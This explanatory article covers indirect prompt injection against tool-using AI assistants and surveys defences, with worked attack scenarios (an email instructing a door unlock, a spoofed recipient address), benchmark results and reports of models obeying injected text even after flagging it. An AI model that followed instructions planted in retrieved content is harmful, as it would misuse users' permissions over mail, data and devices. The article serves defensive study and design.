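# Limits on what untrusted content can make an AI assistant do, and how outsiders infer protections that vendors do not publish

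## Why does it matter what retrieved text can make an assistant do?

A current AI assistant consists of a language model, which produces text, and the software around it. The software passes the user's message to the model, fetches emails, documents and web pages, and carries out the actions the model proposes, such as saving a note or switching off a lamp. Much of the text an assistant processes comes from neither the user nor the developer. Security researchers use the term "untrusted content" for text, images or files from any such outside source that enter the model's context (the working text from which it produces its next output). Examples include a newsletter and a calendar invitation from someone the user has never met. Most untrusted content is harmless, but some contains instructions, and an assistant may carry those out with the user's permissions.

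Some vendors respond by limiting what their assistant can do once untrusted content is in the context, often without publishing the rule. Following a single request is the easiest way to see what such a limit protects.

### One request, from message to answer

A hypothetical assistant has five tools, which are functions it can call. They let it search flights, search the user's mail, read and change the calendar, save facts to a memory that lasts between conversations, and control the lights, locks and heating at home.

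The user opens a message from a plumber and types "summarise this email". The request goes first to the orchestrator, the model or program that plans the task and decides which tools to call. (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for ordinary software with no language model in it.) The orchestrator combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's message into a context, and sends it to the model.

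The model cannot open a mailbox, but it can output a structured line that names a tool and fills in its parameters, as Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* explains. Here, the line would contain the name of the mail tool and the identifier of the open message. The application around the model then runs the call, a step that Google's developer guide *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes as the developer's responsibility. The application fetches the email, adds its text to the context and calls the model again.

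The stranger's text enters at this point. The context now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the plumber wrote, in one run of text. The model uses all of it to produce either a summary or another tool call, and this loop may repeat several times before the user sees an answer. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does before the next one. The email often stays in the context after its turn ends, because applications commonly resend the conversation so far each time they call the model.

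The line that proposes a tool call contains the tool's name and parameters, but no record of whose words prompted the call. The application therefore receives a calendar entry in the same form whether the request came from the user or from the plumber's email.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. Web developers used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, and attackers exploited this by typing in commands of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, known as SQL injection, by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value that the engine never runs.

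In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, warns against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whether the developer wrote it or the system retrieved it. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as part of its task.

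In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content so that an assistant reading it will follow them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves text from elsewhere, an attacker with no access to the application can put instructions on a web page it will find or send them to an email address it reads. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The threats they listed included mail assistants that read private data and send it on, and injected text that copies itself into an assistant's memory and so survives into later sessions.

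Researchers can measure how weak the boundary between instructions and data is by placing a probe, an instruction unrelated to the task, in either the part of the input meant for instructions or the part meant for data. A model that separates the two well carries out the probe in the first position and ignores it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced this measure, applied it to nine leading models of the time, and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart. Putting the instructions in the system prompt (the slot reserved for the developer) and the data in the user's slot did not make the models separate them either. Rewording prompts and further training also failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, uses a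 set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs for the same test.

Those nine models are several generations old, and vendors have since trained their models to give priority to the developer and the user. This training makes models obey injected text less often. In David C's view, it still imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Vendors have made similar concessions. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

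### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write anywhere in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records, even though the customer had no permission to write to that file.

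According to Hardy, the loss occurred because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the system, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. He favoured capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not point the compiler at it.

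The parallel with the assistant is close. The user has lent it authority over a mailbox, a calendar and a front door, the plumber has authority over none of these, and the plumber's email can still steer a program that has all of it. There is one important difference. Programmers could rewrite the compiler so that it named the authority behind each request. With a language model there is no obvious place to make that change, because one computation over the whole context produces every call. This is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the damage instead of counting on a cure. (Some designs try to restore the missing information from outside the model, by labelling data with its origin.)

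Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the program a new permission. The same can happen to a tool that only summarises email when a developer connects it to the calendar.

### The harm depends on the tool

Suppose the plumber's email contains an instruction and the model follows it. If the assistant had no tools, the worst result would be a false or slanted summary, which can do real damage, but only by misleading the user. With the five tools connected, the outcome depends on which one the model calls.

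| Tool | What it touches | What an injected instruction could bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Public fares and timetables | A pointless search |
| Mail search | Private correspondence | Other messages enter the context, and a later call or a link in the answer may carry them out |
| Calendar | Private appointments, and the power to change them | Exposure of the user's plans, or false and missing entries |
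| Memory | What the assistant takes as given in later conversations | A false "fact" that outlives the email |
| Home control | Lights, locks, heating | A physical change in the house |

Every tool here except flight search is a sensitive tool, meaning that it reads private data, changes something or sends information out. Mail search is sensitive even though it only fetches data, because that data is private. The category therefore differs from the usual division between tools that fetch data and tools that take action.

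A vendor can try to reduce the harm by detecting malicious text before the model acts on it. Vendors usually use a classifier, a separate model that labels an input, output or action as acceptable or not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that this makes attacks harder, since an attacker now has to get past two models instead of one, but they consider it a heuristic that offers no guarantees. Filters for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

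The tools, by contrast, form a short list that the vendor wrote. A tool restriction limits which of them the assistant may call once untrusted content is in the context. Applying it requires knowing only that the plumber's email came from outside, not whether it is malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the aim strictly, saying that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. David C passes on a looser version from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under this version, a model reading a random correspondent's email should not be able to operate the door lock, because nobody would let the correspondent operate it.

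The argument for restricting tools is that a vendor can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how good the next attack will be. But users want an assistant to act on the text it retrieves. "Read the airline's email and put the flight in my calendar" is a reasonable request, and a strict rule blocks it along with the attack. Restricting tools also doesn't stop retrieved text from manipulating the assistant's summary of it.

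### How common are injections?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count so far. The team processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then grouped repeated patterns and inspected the doubtful ones by hand to discard tutorials, news articles and code samples that only discuss injections. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, and on only 285 hosts. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. Because the team queried those engines for the phrases directly, the extra cases add variety but can't be used to estimate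 prevalence.

Most of these injections have purposes other than theft. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites. Across the whole collection, 8,894 were meant to disrupt automated readers, mostly by making them output junk, while 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing the content and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. An injection could fall into several categories. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors.

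Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by giving 100 of them to 13 models, in four representations of the web page, and asking for a summary each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models reading plain text followed it in 8% of runs, and commercial closed models followed it in 5 of 800. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a defence that relies on the model detecting injections can fail even when the model detects them.

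These figures are only partly reassuring for the assistant with five tools. The paper describes its count as a lower bound, because the search looked for explicit text under known patterns and would have missed most injections in other languages and all of those in images. The count also leaves out email, since Common Crawl contains no mailboxes. The experiment measured summaries, not tool calls, and it used injections as found on the web, many of them aimed at crawlers. Someone who writes to a particular person's assistant can choose the target and try repeatedly, so a failure rate of 0.6% is weak protection if the assistant can unlock a door.

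Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few malicious cases showed little sophistication. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no absolute count, so the size of the increase is unclear. Serious attacks on the open web look rare for now, so the case for limiting tools rests more on the damage one successful attack could do than on how often people try.

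### Protections that outsiders can and cannot read about

A guardrail is any protection around a model's inputs, outputs or actions, whether it comes from training, a classifier or ordinary code. Some guardrails are documented, meaning the vendor has publicly described what they do. A protection is undocumented if the vendor has not disclosed that it exists or how it works, so outsiders have to learn about it by watching how the assistant behaves.

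The basic method is the black-box test, in which the tester sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. She could email herself a harmless request, such as to add a dentist's appointment, and ask the assistant to summarise the email. She then types the same request herself in a fresh conversation. If the assistant adds the appointment only the second time, the origin of the request seems to have mattered. Like the probe test, this places the same instruction in two places, but the tester cannot see what the orchestrator put into the context.

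She also cannot see why the first request failed. The vendor's code may block calendar calls whenever an email is in the context. A classifier may have flagged the message, the vendor may have trained the model to ignore requests in emails, or the model may just not have followed this one on this occasion. She would see the same result in all four cases. Researchers who inferred unpublished limits in Google's Gemini assistant from its behaviour had the same problem.

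## What forms can a limit on tool use take?

A designer can write a tool restriction down exactly, and most of the published versions are variations on one rule.

### The basic rule

Suppose the model proposes a call to a tool $t$ with arguments $a$, which are parameters such as the title and date of a calendar entry. Let $C$ be the context at that moment. The application runs the call only if

$$\neg U(C)\;\lor\; t\notin S\;\lor\; (t,a)\in K$$

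$U(C)$ is true if any part of the context is untrusted, $S$ is the set of sensitive tools, and $K$ is the set of calls that the user has confirmed. The call goes ahead if the context holds no untrusted content, the tool is not sensitive, or the user has confirmed this tool with these arguments. Once the plumber's email is in the context, the assistant can still search for flights, but it cannot unlock the door unless the user confirms.

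$K$ contains pairs because a user who approves a dinner on Friday has not approved one on Saturday. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the software executes an action other than the one the user approved.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes a stricter version with no exception for confirmation. Every piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted, which security researchers call taint tracking. A tool call with real consequences may run only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted.

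### Which tools the rule covers

Whether a tool belongs in $S$ may depend on what else the assistant can do. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An assistant that reads strangers' email and searches the whole mailbox satisfies this rule as long as it cannot change anything or communicate externally.

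A designer can also set limits according to how much harm an action could do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) rates actions for severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, changing a physical device's setting 9, and sending confidential data out 10. In one of the paper's designs, the user must always confirm actions rated 8 or higher, and must also confirm those rated 3 or higher once untrusted content has entered the session. Except when confidential data is sent out, the rating depends only on the tool, so writing a false report scores 3, the same as writing a true one.

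Public lookups usually stay outside $S$, but they can leak private data if the model includes it in a search query or web address sent to somebody else's server. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. Unlike the basic rule, this setting has no $U(C)$, so once a user or administrator switches it on, it applies whatever the context contains.

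### Which text activates it

If any untrusted content activates the rule, the rule applies after the assistant reads almost any email or web page, so some designs activate it only for certain sources. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), an agent that operates a desktop treats web pages as untrusted from the start. It trusts the terminal (a window for typed commands) until a command there prints something the user did not write, such as the contents of a download. Costa and colleagues label individual fields, so the body of an email can be untrusted while the date added by the mail system is trusted.

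Sorting by source fails when a trusted tool returns text written by a stranger, as *Agenra* (2026) points out. For example, anyone who sends an invitation can write a title in the user's calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant mostly through such titles. It seems safer to sort text by who could have written it than by which tool fetched it. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists the possible writers. If Anna or Ben could have written one document, and Ben or Carla another, the label on a summary of both lists all three names.

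### How long it lasts

Read literally, the basic rule applies for as long as the untrusted text stays in the context. A designer can change how long it applies by changing what $U$ examines. Let $C_i$ be the content that arrived in turn $i$, $n$ the current turn, and $M$ whatever the assistant has loaded from its memory.

- For a limit that lasts one turn, the rule uses $U(C_n)$.
- For a limit that lasts the conversation, it uses $U(C_1\cup\dots\cup C_n)$.
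- For a limit that extends across stored memory, it uses $U(C_1\cup\dots\cup C_n\cup M)$, and each memory keeps the label of the text it came from.

A limit that lasts only one turn is the most convenient but also the weakest, because an email retrieved in that turn usually stays in the context for later ones. Nassi and colleagues got injected instructions to take effect in Gemini after the turn that retrieved them.

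A limit for the whole conversation closes this gap but makes the agent much less useful. When Costa and colleagues applied one to a simple agent, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 75% to 37%, with no attack under way.

Even this limit doesn't cover a false "fact" that the assistant has saved to memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) therefore keeps the label on text when it is stored. Anything the model writes after exposure to untrusted content counts as untrusted when the assistant loads it again, and only a procedure outside the model can clear the label. After a few months of ordinary use, much of an assistant's memory could be labelled untrusted. Nassi and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of blocking the assistant from saving memories after it has used a tool that brings in external data.

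### What lifts it

Under the basic rule, the user lifts the limit one call at a time. An "always allow" button is much broader because it adds a tool to $K$ with every possible argument.

The user can also vouch for the text, so that it no longer counts as untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this "endorsement" in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their example is a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls separately. But if the email contains an injection, one mistaken endorsement allows every call the injection triggers. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrecy, in which the user would declare private data free to share, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

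An explicit request can take the place of a confirmation. Let $R(q)$ be the set of tools that the user requests in message $q$. The last condition of the rule then becomes $t\in R(q)$. If the user writes "Read Anna's email and add the dinner to my calendar", $R(q)$ contains the mail and calendar tools but not the door lock. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly treats an action driven by retrieved text as legitimate if the user explicitly invited that kind of work. But some component has to interpret the request, and a request like "do whatever Anna's email says" permits nearly anything.

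Under Meta's rule, starting a new session with a fresh context also resets the limit.

### The tool, its arguments or the destination

A rule that checks only the tool's name admits many attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working attack variants and checked how many each kind of rule would admit. A list of permitted tools admitted 27, careful checks on the tool's arguments admitted 6, and permissions tied to the user's particular task admitted 1.

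Checking arguments also lets a designer be more lenient. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of a web page. Costa et al. would require the decision to send and the recipient to come from trusted text, but would let the message depend on the page. An injection in the page could then change the message but not its recipient.

A rule about destinations compares the people allowed to read the data in a call, $\mathrm{readers}(a)$, with everyone who can read the channel the data goes to, $D$. Costa and colleagues permit the call only if $D\subseteq\mathrm{readers}(a)$. If Anna and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, a summary of both may go only to Ben. An injection can still trigger the call, but the rule limits the damage. It also covers a case that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes, in which every call matches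 what the user wanted but the arguments still carry private data to the wrong place. Meta suggests cruder versions, such as sending only to trusted recipients and never opening a web address that the agent composed itself.

### Four rules and three requests

To see how these choices affect the example assistant, suppose the plumber's email contains an instruction to unlock the front door, and the model follows it. Anna's email is an ordinary dinner invitation, and the user asks about it in a separate conversation. The request about the light comes one turn after the summary of the plumber's email.

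| Rule | "Summarise this email" (the plumber's) | "Read Anna's email and add the dinner to my calendar" | "Turn off the hall light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sensitive tools for the rest of the turn | Stops the unlock call | Breaks the request: the assistant reads the email but cannot add the dinner | Works, with the plumber's text still in the context |
| Block sensitive tools for the rest of the conversation | Stops the unlock call | Breaks the request | Breaks the request |
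| Confirm every sensitive call | Asks before reading the mail and again before unlocking the door, which the user has to refuse | Works after two approvals | Works after one approval |
| Forbid one tool's output from starting another tool | Stops the unlock call | Breaks the request, if the rule is strict | Works, with the plumber's text still in the context |

Only the confirmation rule lets the assistant carry out the dinner request as the user typed it. With the one-turn block or the ban on chaining, she can send a second message asking for the calendar entry. The call is then allowed because the details are already in the context and the assistant has fetched nothing in the new turn. An injected instruction could trigger a call in a later turn for the same reason. If the block lasts for the whole conversation, she would have to start a new conversation and type in the details herself.

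The ban on chaining depends on what counts as one tool "starting" another. The application cannot tell whether the user's request or Anna's email prompted the calendar call, so a strict version refuses every call after the first. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) instead describes software that shows the tool's output to a model and checks whether the model proposes another call. If it does, the software rejects the output or removes the part that prompted the call. "Dinner on Friday at seven?" would probably pass, and the assistant could then add the dinner to the calendar. "Please put this in your calendar" might not pass, even though the user wants the dinner added.

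Applied for the whole conversation, the basic rule requires one approval for the dinner, one for the light and none for reading the mail. If explicit requests are exempt, the dinner and the light need no approval, but the unlock call still does. That looks like the best compromise for this assistant. The email could still supply a wrong date or a fictitious dinner, which is tolerable in a calendar. False details would be less tolerable in a payment, so the designer would also want the user to confirm the arguments.

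### The proposals of Nassi, Cohen and Yair

Nassi and colleagues propose a combination of measures for assistants that, like Gemini, use an orchestrator to hand tasks to specialised agents, such as those for mail, calendar and home devices.

With context isolation, each agent shares only its output with the orchestrator, not its working text. The home agent therefore never reads raw calendar data. The output can still contain a stranger's words, which then reach the model that plans the next step.

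Limits on chained calls allow only the orchestrator to launch an agent. If a single run of the model triggers several of the same agent's tools, the user must confirm each one after the first.

The paper also proposes a measure it calls control flow integrity, a term borrowed from software security, and describes it in two ways. In the list of measures, the user confirms operations that involve external data. In the later discussion of risk, a policy prevents the assistant from saving memories or launching agents once such data has arrived. The difference matters to users, because Anna could still approve the action in the dinner example if the assistant asked for confirmation, but a ban would block it.

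Finally, the assistant can compare what it would do with and without the external data, and ask the user whenever the two differ. This works well on the plumber's email, since nothing in "summarise this email" leads to unlocking a door. For the dinner, the result depends on what the assistant compares. If it compares only tool names, the calendar call follows from the request alone and passes. If it also compares arguments, the user gets a prompt, because the date and place come from the email. Nassi and colleagues don't specify which they mean.

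They rate 73% of the threats as high to critical before the measures. With the full set of measures and simple checks on inputs and outputs, they estimate that every threat would rate between very low and medium. These ratings are their own estimates, not measurements. To get a likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3, including the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time, and averaged the scores.

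The "unlikely" rating is close to its cutoff. With the measures in place, the six factor scores add up to 7, an average of 1.17, and "unlikely" ends at 1.2. One extra point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely", and under the paper's matrix the risk of stolen emails or opened windows would then rise from medium to high. All five classes of attack also receive the same six scores, although the paper lists five measures against some classes and only the chaining limit against one.

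Nassi and colleagues excluded one further proposal, a countdown with a cancel button, from the estimate because it makes the user responsible for prevention. But the chaining limits, the confirmation after external data and the comparison also end with a question to the user.

### Do users read the confirmations?

People who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company's programming assistant now uses a classifier by default instead of asking for permission. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, which is weak evidence of habit because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early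 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Shell commands are also harder to judge than a prompt like "Unlock the front door?". Still, smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking for approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command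 would do.

Confirmation can fail even with an attentive user if the attacker gets many tries. Someone who catches nine out of ten bad requests has a 52% chance of approving at least one of seven ($1-0.9^7$). Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model with human approval as the only barrier. Severe actions got through in 92.6% of episodes even when the simulated reviewer never tired. They propose capping the requests per episode and having the software refuse the rest automatically. Their reviewer is a formula with assumed error rates, so the percentages aren't estimates for real people.

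Designers can reduce the number of confirmation prompts, as the basic rule already does by asking only when untrusted content is present. On a standard set of tasks, Kolluri and colleagues counted 48.2 confirmations when every consequential call needed one and 32.4 when only calls that violated the policy did. The agent completed the same share of tasks either way. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, asking less often about severe actions in clean sessions, while still asking after untrusted content, cut the reviewer's work by about a third without increasing harm.

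The wording of the prompts probably also matters. The Claude Code users who rejected 3% of individual commands rejected 39% of plans. The plans may have been worse than the commands, but it may also be easier to form an opinion about a plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in actual products show only a raw command on a single line. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show where the data came from. For example, a user who learns that the request to unlock her door followed an email from a plumber has a reason to refuse. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions with a defined scope 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts.

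Anthropic has gone further and moved most of these decisions from the user to a classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and let the other 116 through. The company says this does not eliminate the risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

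## How are the limits enforced, and what do they cost?

Anthropic's classifier enforces a limit without asking the user. A vendor can also train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or write code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. The three methods fail in different ways, and they look different to the user when they work.

### Training, classifiers and code

A developer can enforce limits by training the model itself, for example by putting a special separator between instructions and data and fine-tuning the model to respect it. Recent models resist ordinary injections well. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models without any added defence on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at most 3.1%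 succeeded against each of the other three.

The same models did worse when the malicious text was in a skill file (reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task) or a tool's description. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 29.8% of the time on a skill-file benchmark and 35.6% of the time on a tool-description benchmark, compared with 1.2% and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues think text in these places looks to the model like part of the tool's normal purpose. AgentDojo's attacks have also been public since 2024, so vendors may have trained their models on similar ones.

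Training a model to resist malicious instructions does not guarantee that it will. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of inputs designed to fool a model. When training does work, the user may not notice the attack. GPT-5.4 openly refused the malicious instruction in 95% of the AgentDojo scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 53%, and in another 43% the attack failed without any refusal.

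A classifier can err in both directions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, applied a small injection detector to the text that tools returned to GPT-4o on AgentDojo. It cut successful attacks from 26.2% to 9.8%, but it intervened wrongly in 65% of harmless tasks, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 78% to 41%. More permissive detectors have the opposite problem. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, found that one called PromptGuard2 left the agent useful but let through more than 46% of attacks in the worst case. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied users who try to extract secrets from an assistant, and found that defences relying on a model, including an input classifier, eventually failed while a filter written in code held. (Most of that team works for Swept AI,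 which sells such testing.)

When a classifier intervenes, the user may get an error message, or find that an email is missing or a task is unfinished. She can't tell from a score above some threshold which sentence caused it.

Code outside the model can give a firmer guarantee, because a rule that blocks the door-lock tool works whatever the model outputs. This holds only if the rule covers every tool that can open the door and the application records that the plumber's email came from outside. Code often fails by blocking something the user wanted, and she then sees a refused call, a request for confirmation or a task that stops halfway.

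### Instructions in the prompt against a gate outside the model

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same attacks. The agent it tests helps run a computer network. It reads a ticket, alert or log and proposes one call to one of six simulated tools, the most dangerous of which changes the network's configuration. In 40 scenarios the text contains an obvious injection, and in another 40 a more plausible one, such as a false claim that someone has approved a change. Ten more scenarios contain a change that really is approved, so a defence that blocks everything fails them. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario.

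| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious injections | Unsafe actions, plausible injections | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second call to the model, as a judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Code that always blocks configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
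| Code that checks the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Instructions in the prompt helped a great deal, but the effect varied by model. With them, Llama 3.1 8B took unsafe actions in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen2.5 7B in 63.75%, so a developer who tests a prompt on one model learns little about how it will work on another. The judge received the proposed call but not the text containing the injection, and it still allowed some unsafe calls.

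The last two defences are both code. One is a fixed block, which cannot distinguish an approved change from a fraudulent one. The other, which the paper calls a policy gate, looks up the approval in a separate system and checks that the tool, the device and the exact change match it. None of the attacks had a genuine approval on record, so the gate's perfect score follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers cannot alter that system. Zero unsafe actions in 240 runs is also compatible with a true rate of unsafe actions of up to 1.6%. Every scenario ends after one tool call, so the test leaves out injections that arrive in the result of an earlier call.

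A personal assistant has no records, like those in a ticketing system, that show whether the user wants her door unlocked, so the code has to get that information mainly from her request.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that do this. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For "Read Anna's email and add the dinner to my calendar", the steps are as follows.

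1. The model receives only the request. It writes a plan with two calls, one to read Anna's email and one to add a calendar entry whose details are still blank.
2. The application stores the plan and will not run any other call.
3. The application fetches the email, and the model uses it to fill in the blanks.

An instruction in the email to unlock the door has no effect, because the plan contains no such call. The dinner request works as typed, which it did not under the one-turn block or a strict ban on chaining. But the email still controls what goes in the blanks, so it could supply a false date or, if the plan were to send a message, change its text. The pattern also cannot handle "do what Anna's email asks", because the model would have to list the calls before reading the email that specifies them.

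In the dual-model pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, a privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software carries results between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address, the software stores it under a name such as `address_1`, and the privileged model receives only that name. The privileged model can then plan to send a message to `address_1`, and the software inserts the real address when it runs the call.

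Some results can go to the planner directly if the software restricts their form. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model can read each file and return only yes or no. A malicious file could be wrongly classed as an invoice, but a yes or no answer can't pass the file's instructions to the planner.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, including its tool calls and its calls to quarantined models. A program extends the fixed plan because it can also specify how each result feeds into later steps.

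### One address, from the inbox to a blocked send

These patterns stop untrusted text from adding tool calls, but the text can still supply false data to a call that the user wanted. Taint tracking is meant to address this. Suppose the user types "Send Anna my travel dates. Her new address is somewhere in my inbox." A stranger has emailed the user, giving his own address as Anna's.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program. The program searches the mailbox, has a quarantined model extract Anna's address, fetches the travel dates and sends them.
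2. The mail tool returns the stranger's message. The software labels the text as coming from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The software stores it as `address_1` and copies the label from the message to the variable.
4. The program reaches the send call, with `address_1` as the recipient.
5. The software compares the label with the policy for that argument, which requires a recipient from a trusted source. The label shows an outside sender, so the software refuses the call.

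The dual-model pattern alone would not have stopped the email from being sent. The privileged model behaved correctly throughout, and the stranger's message didn't need to contain an instruction for this to happen.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works along these lines. It turns the user's request into a program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from. The researchers call these records capabilities, but they are not the access tokens Hardy meant. FIDES, the system in the Microsoft paper by Costa and colleagues, uses the trusted and untrusted labels described earlier. Its rule about permitted readers gives a second reason to refuse this email. If the travel dates are marked for the user and Anna only, the software may not send them to anyone else's address.

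A strict policy also blocks the address when Anna really did send it. Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in code hosting, shopping and daily life, many of which require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, even with no attack under way. The result comes from a competing team and from tasks that suit CaMeL badly, so it is weak evidence of how CaMeL does on work that the agent can plan in advance.

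Hiding text from the planner can even cause a leak. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to send her SSH keys to Alice Miller and says the address is in the user's inbox. A defence called PFI masked the addresses in the inbox, so the planning model made one up and sent the keys to it.

### Four systems from 2026

Several newer systems try to block the stranger's address without blocking Anna's. ROPE checks the origin of each sensitive argument against a rule chosen for the task. ClawGuard drafts rules from the user's request and applies them to every tool call. CheckTool treats retrieved content as suspect if it triggers a tool call. AgentSentry (unrelated to Agent-Sentry) compares what the agent would do with and without the suspicious part of the content. The table gives one representative result for each system, with and without the defense.

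| System | Tested by | Benchmark and model | Successful injections | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| ClawGuard | Zhao and colleagues | SkillInject (skill files), GPT-5.4 | 29.76% → 5.95% | Keeps 91.9% of what the undefended agent completed, on three other benchmarks |
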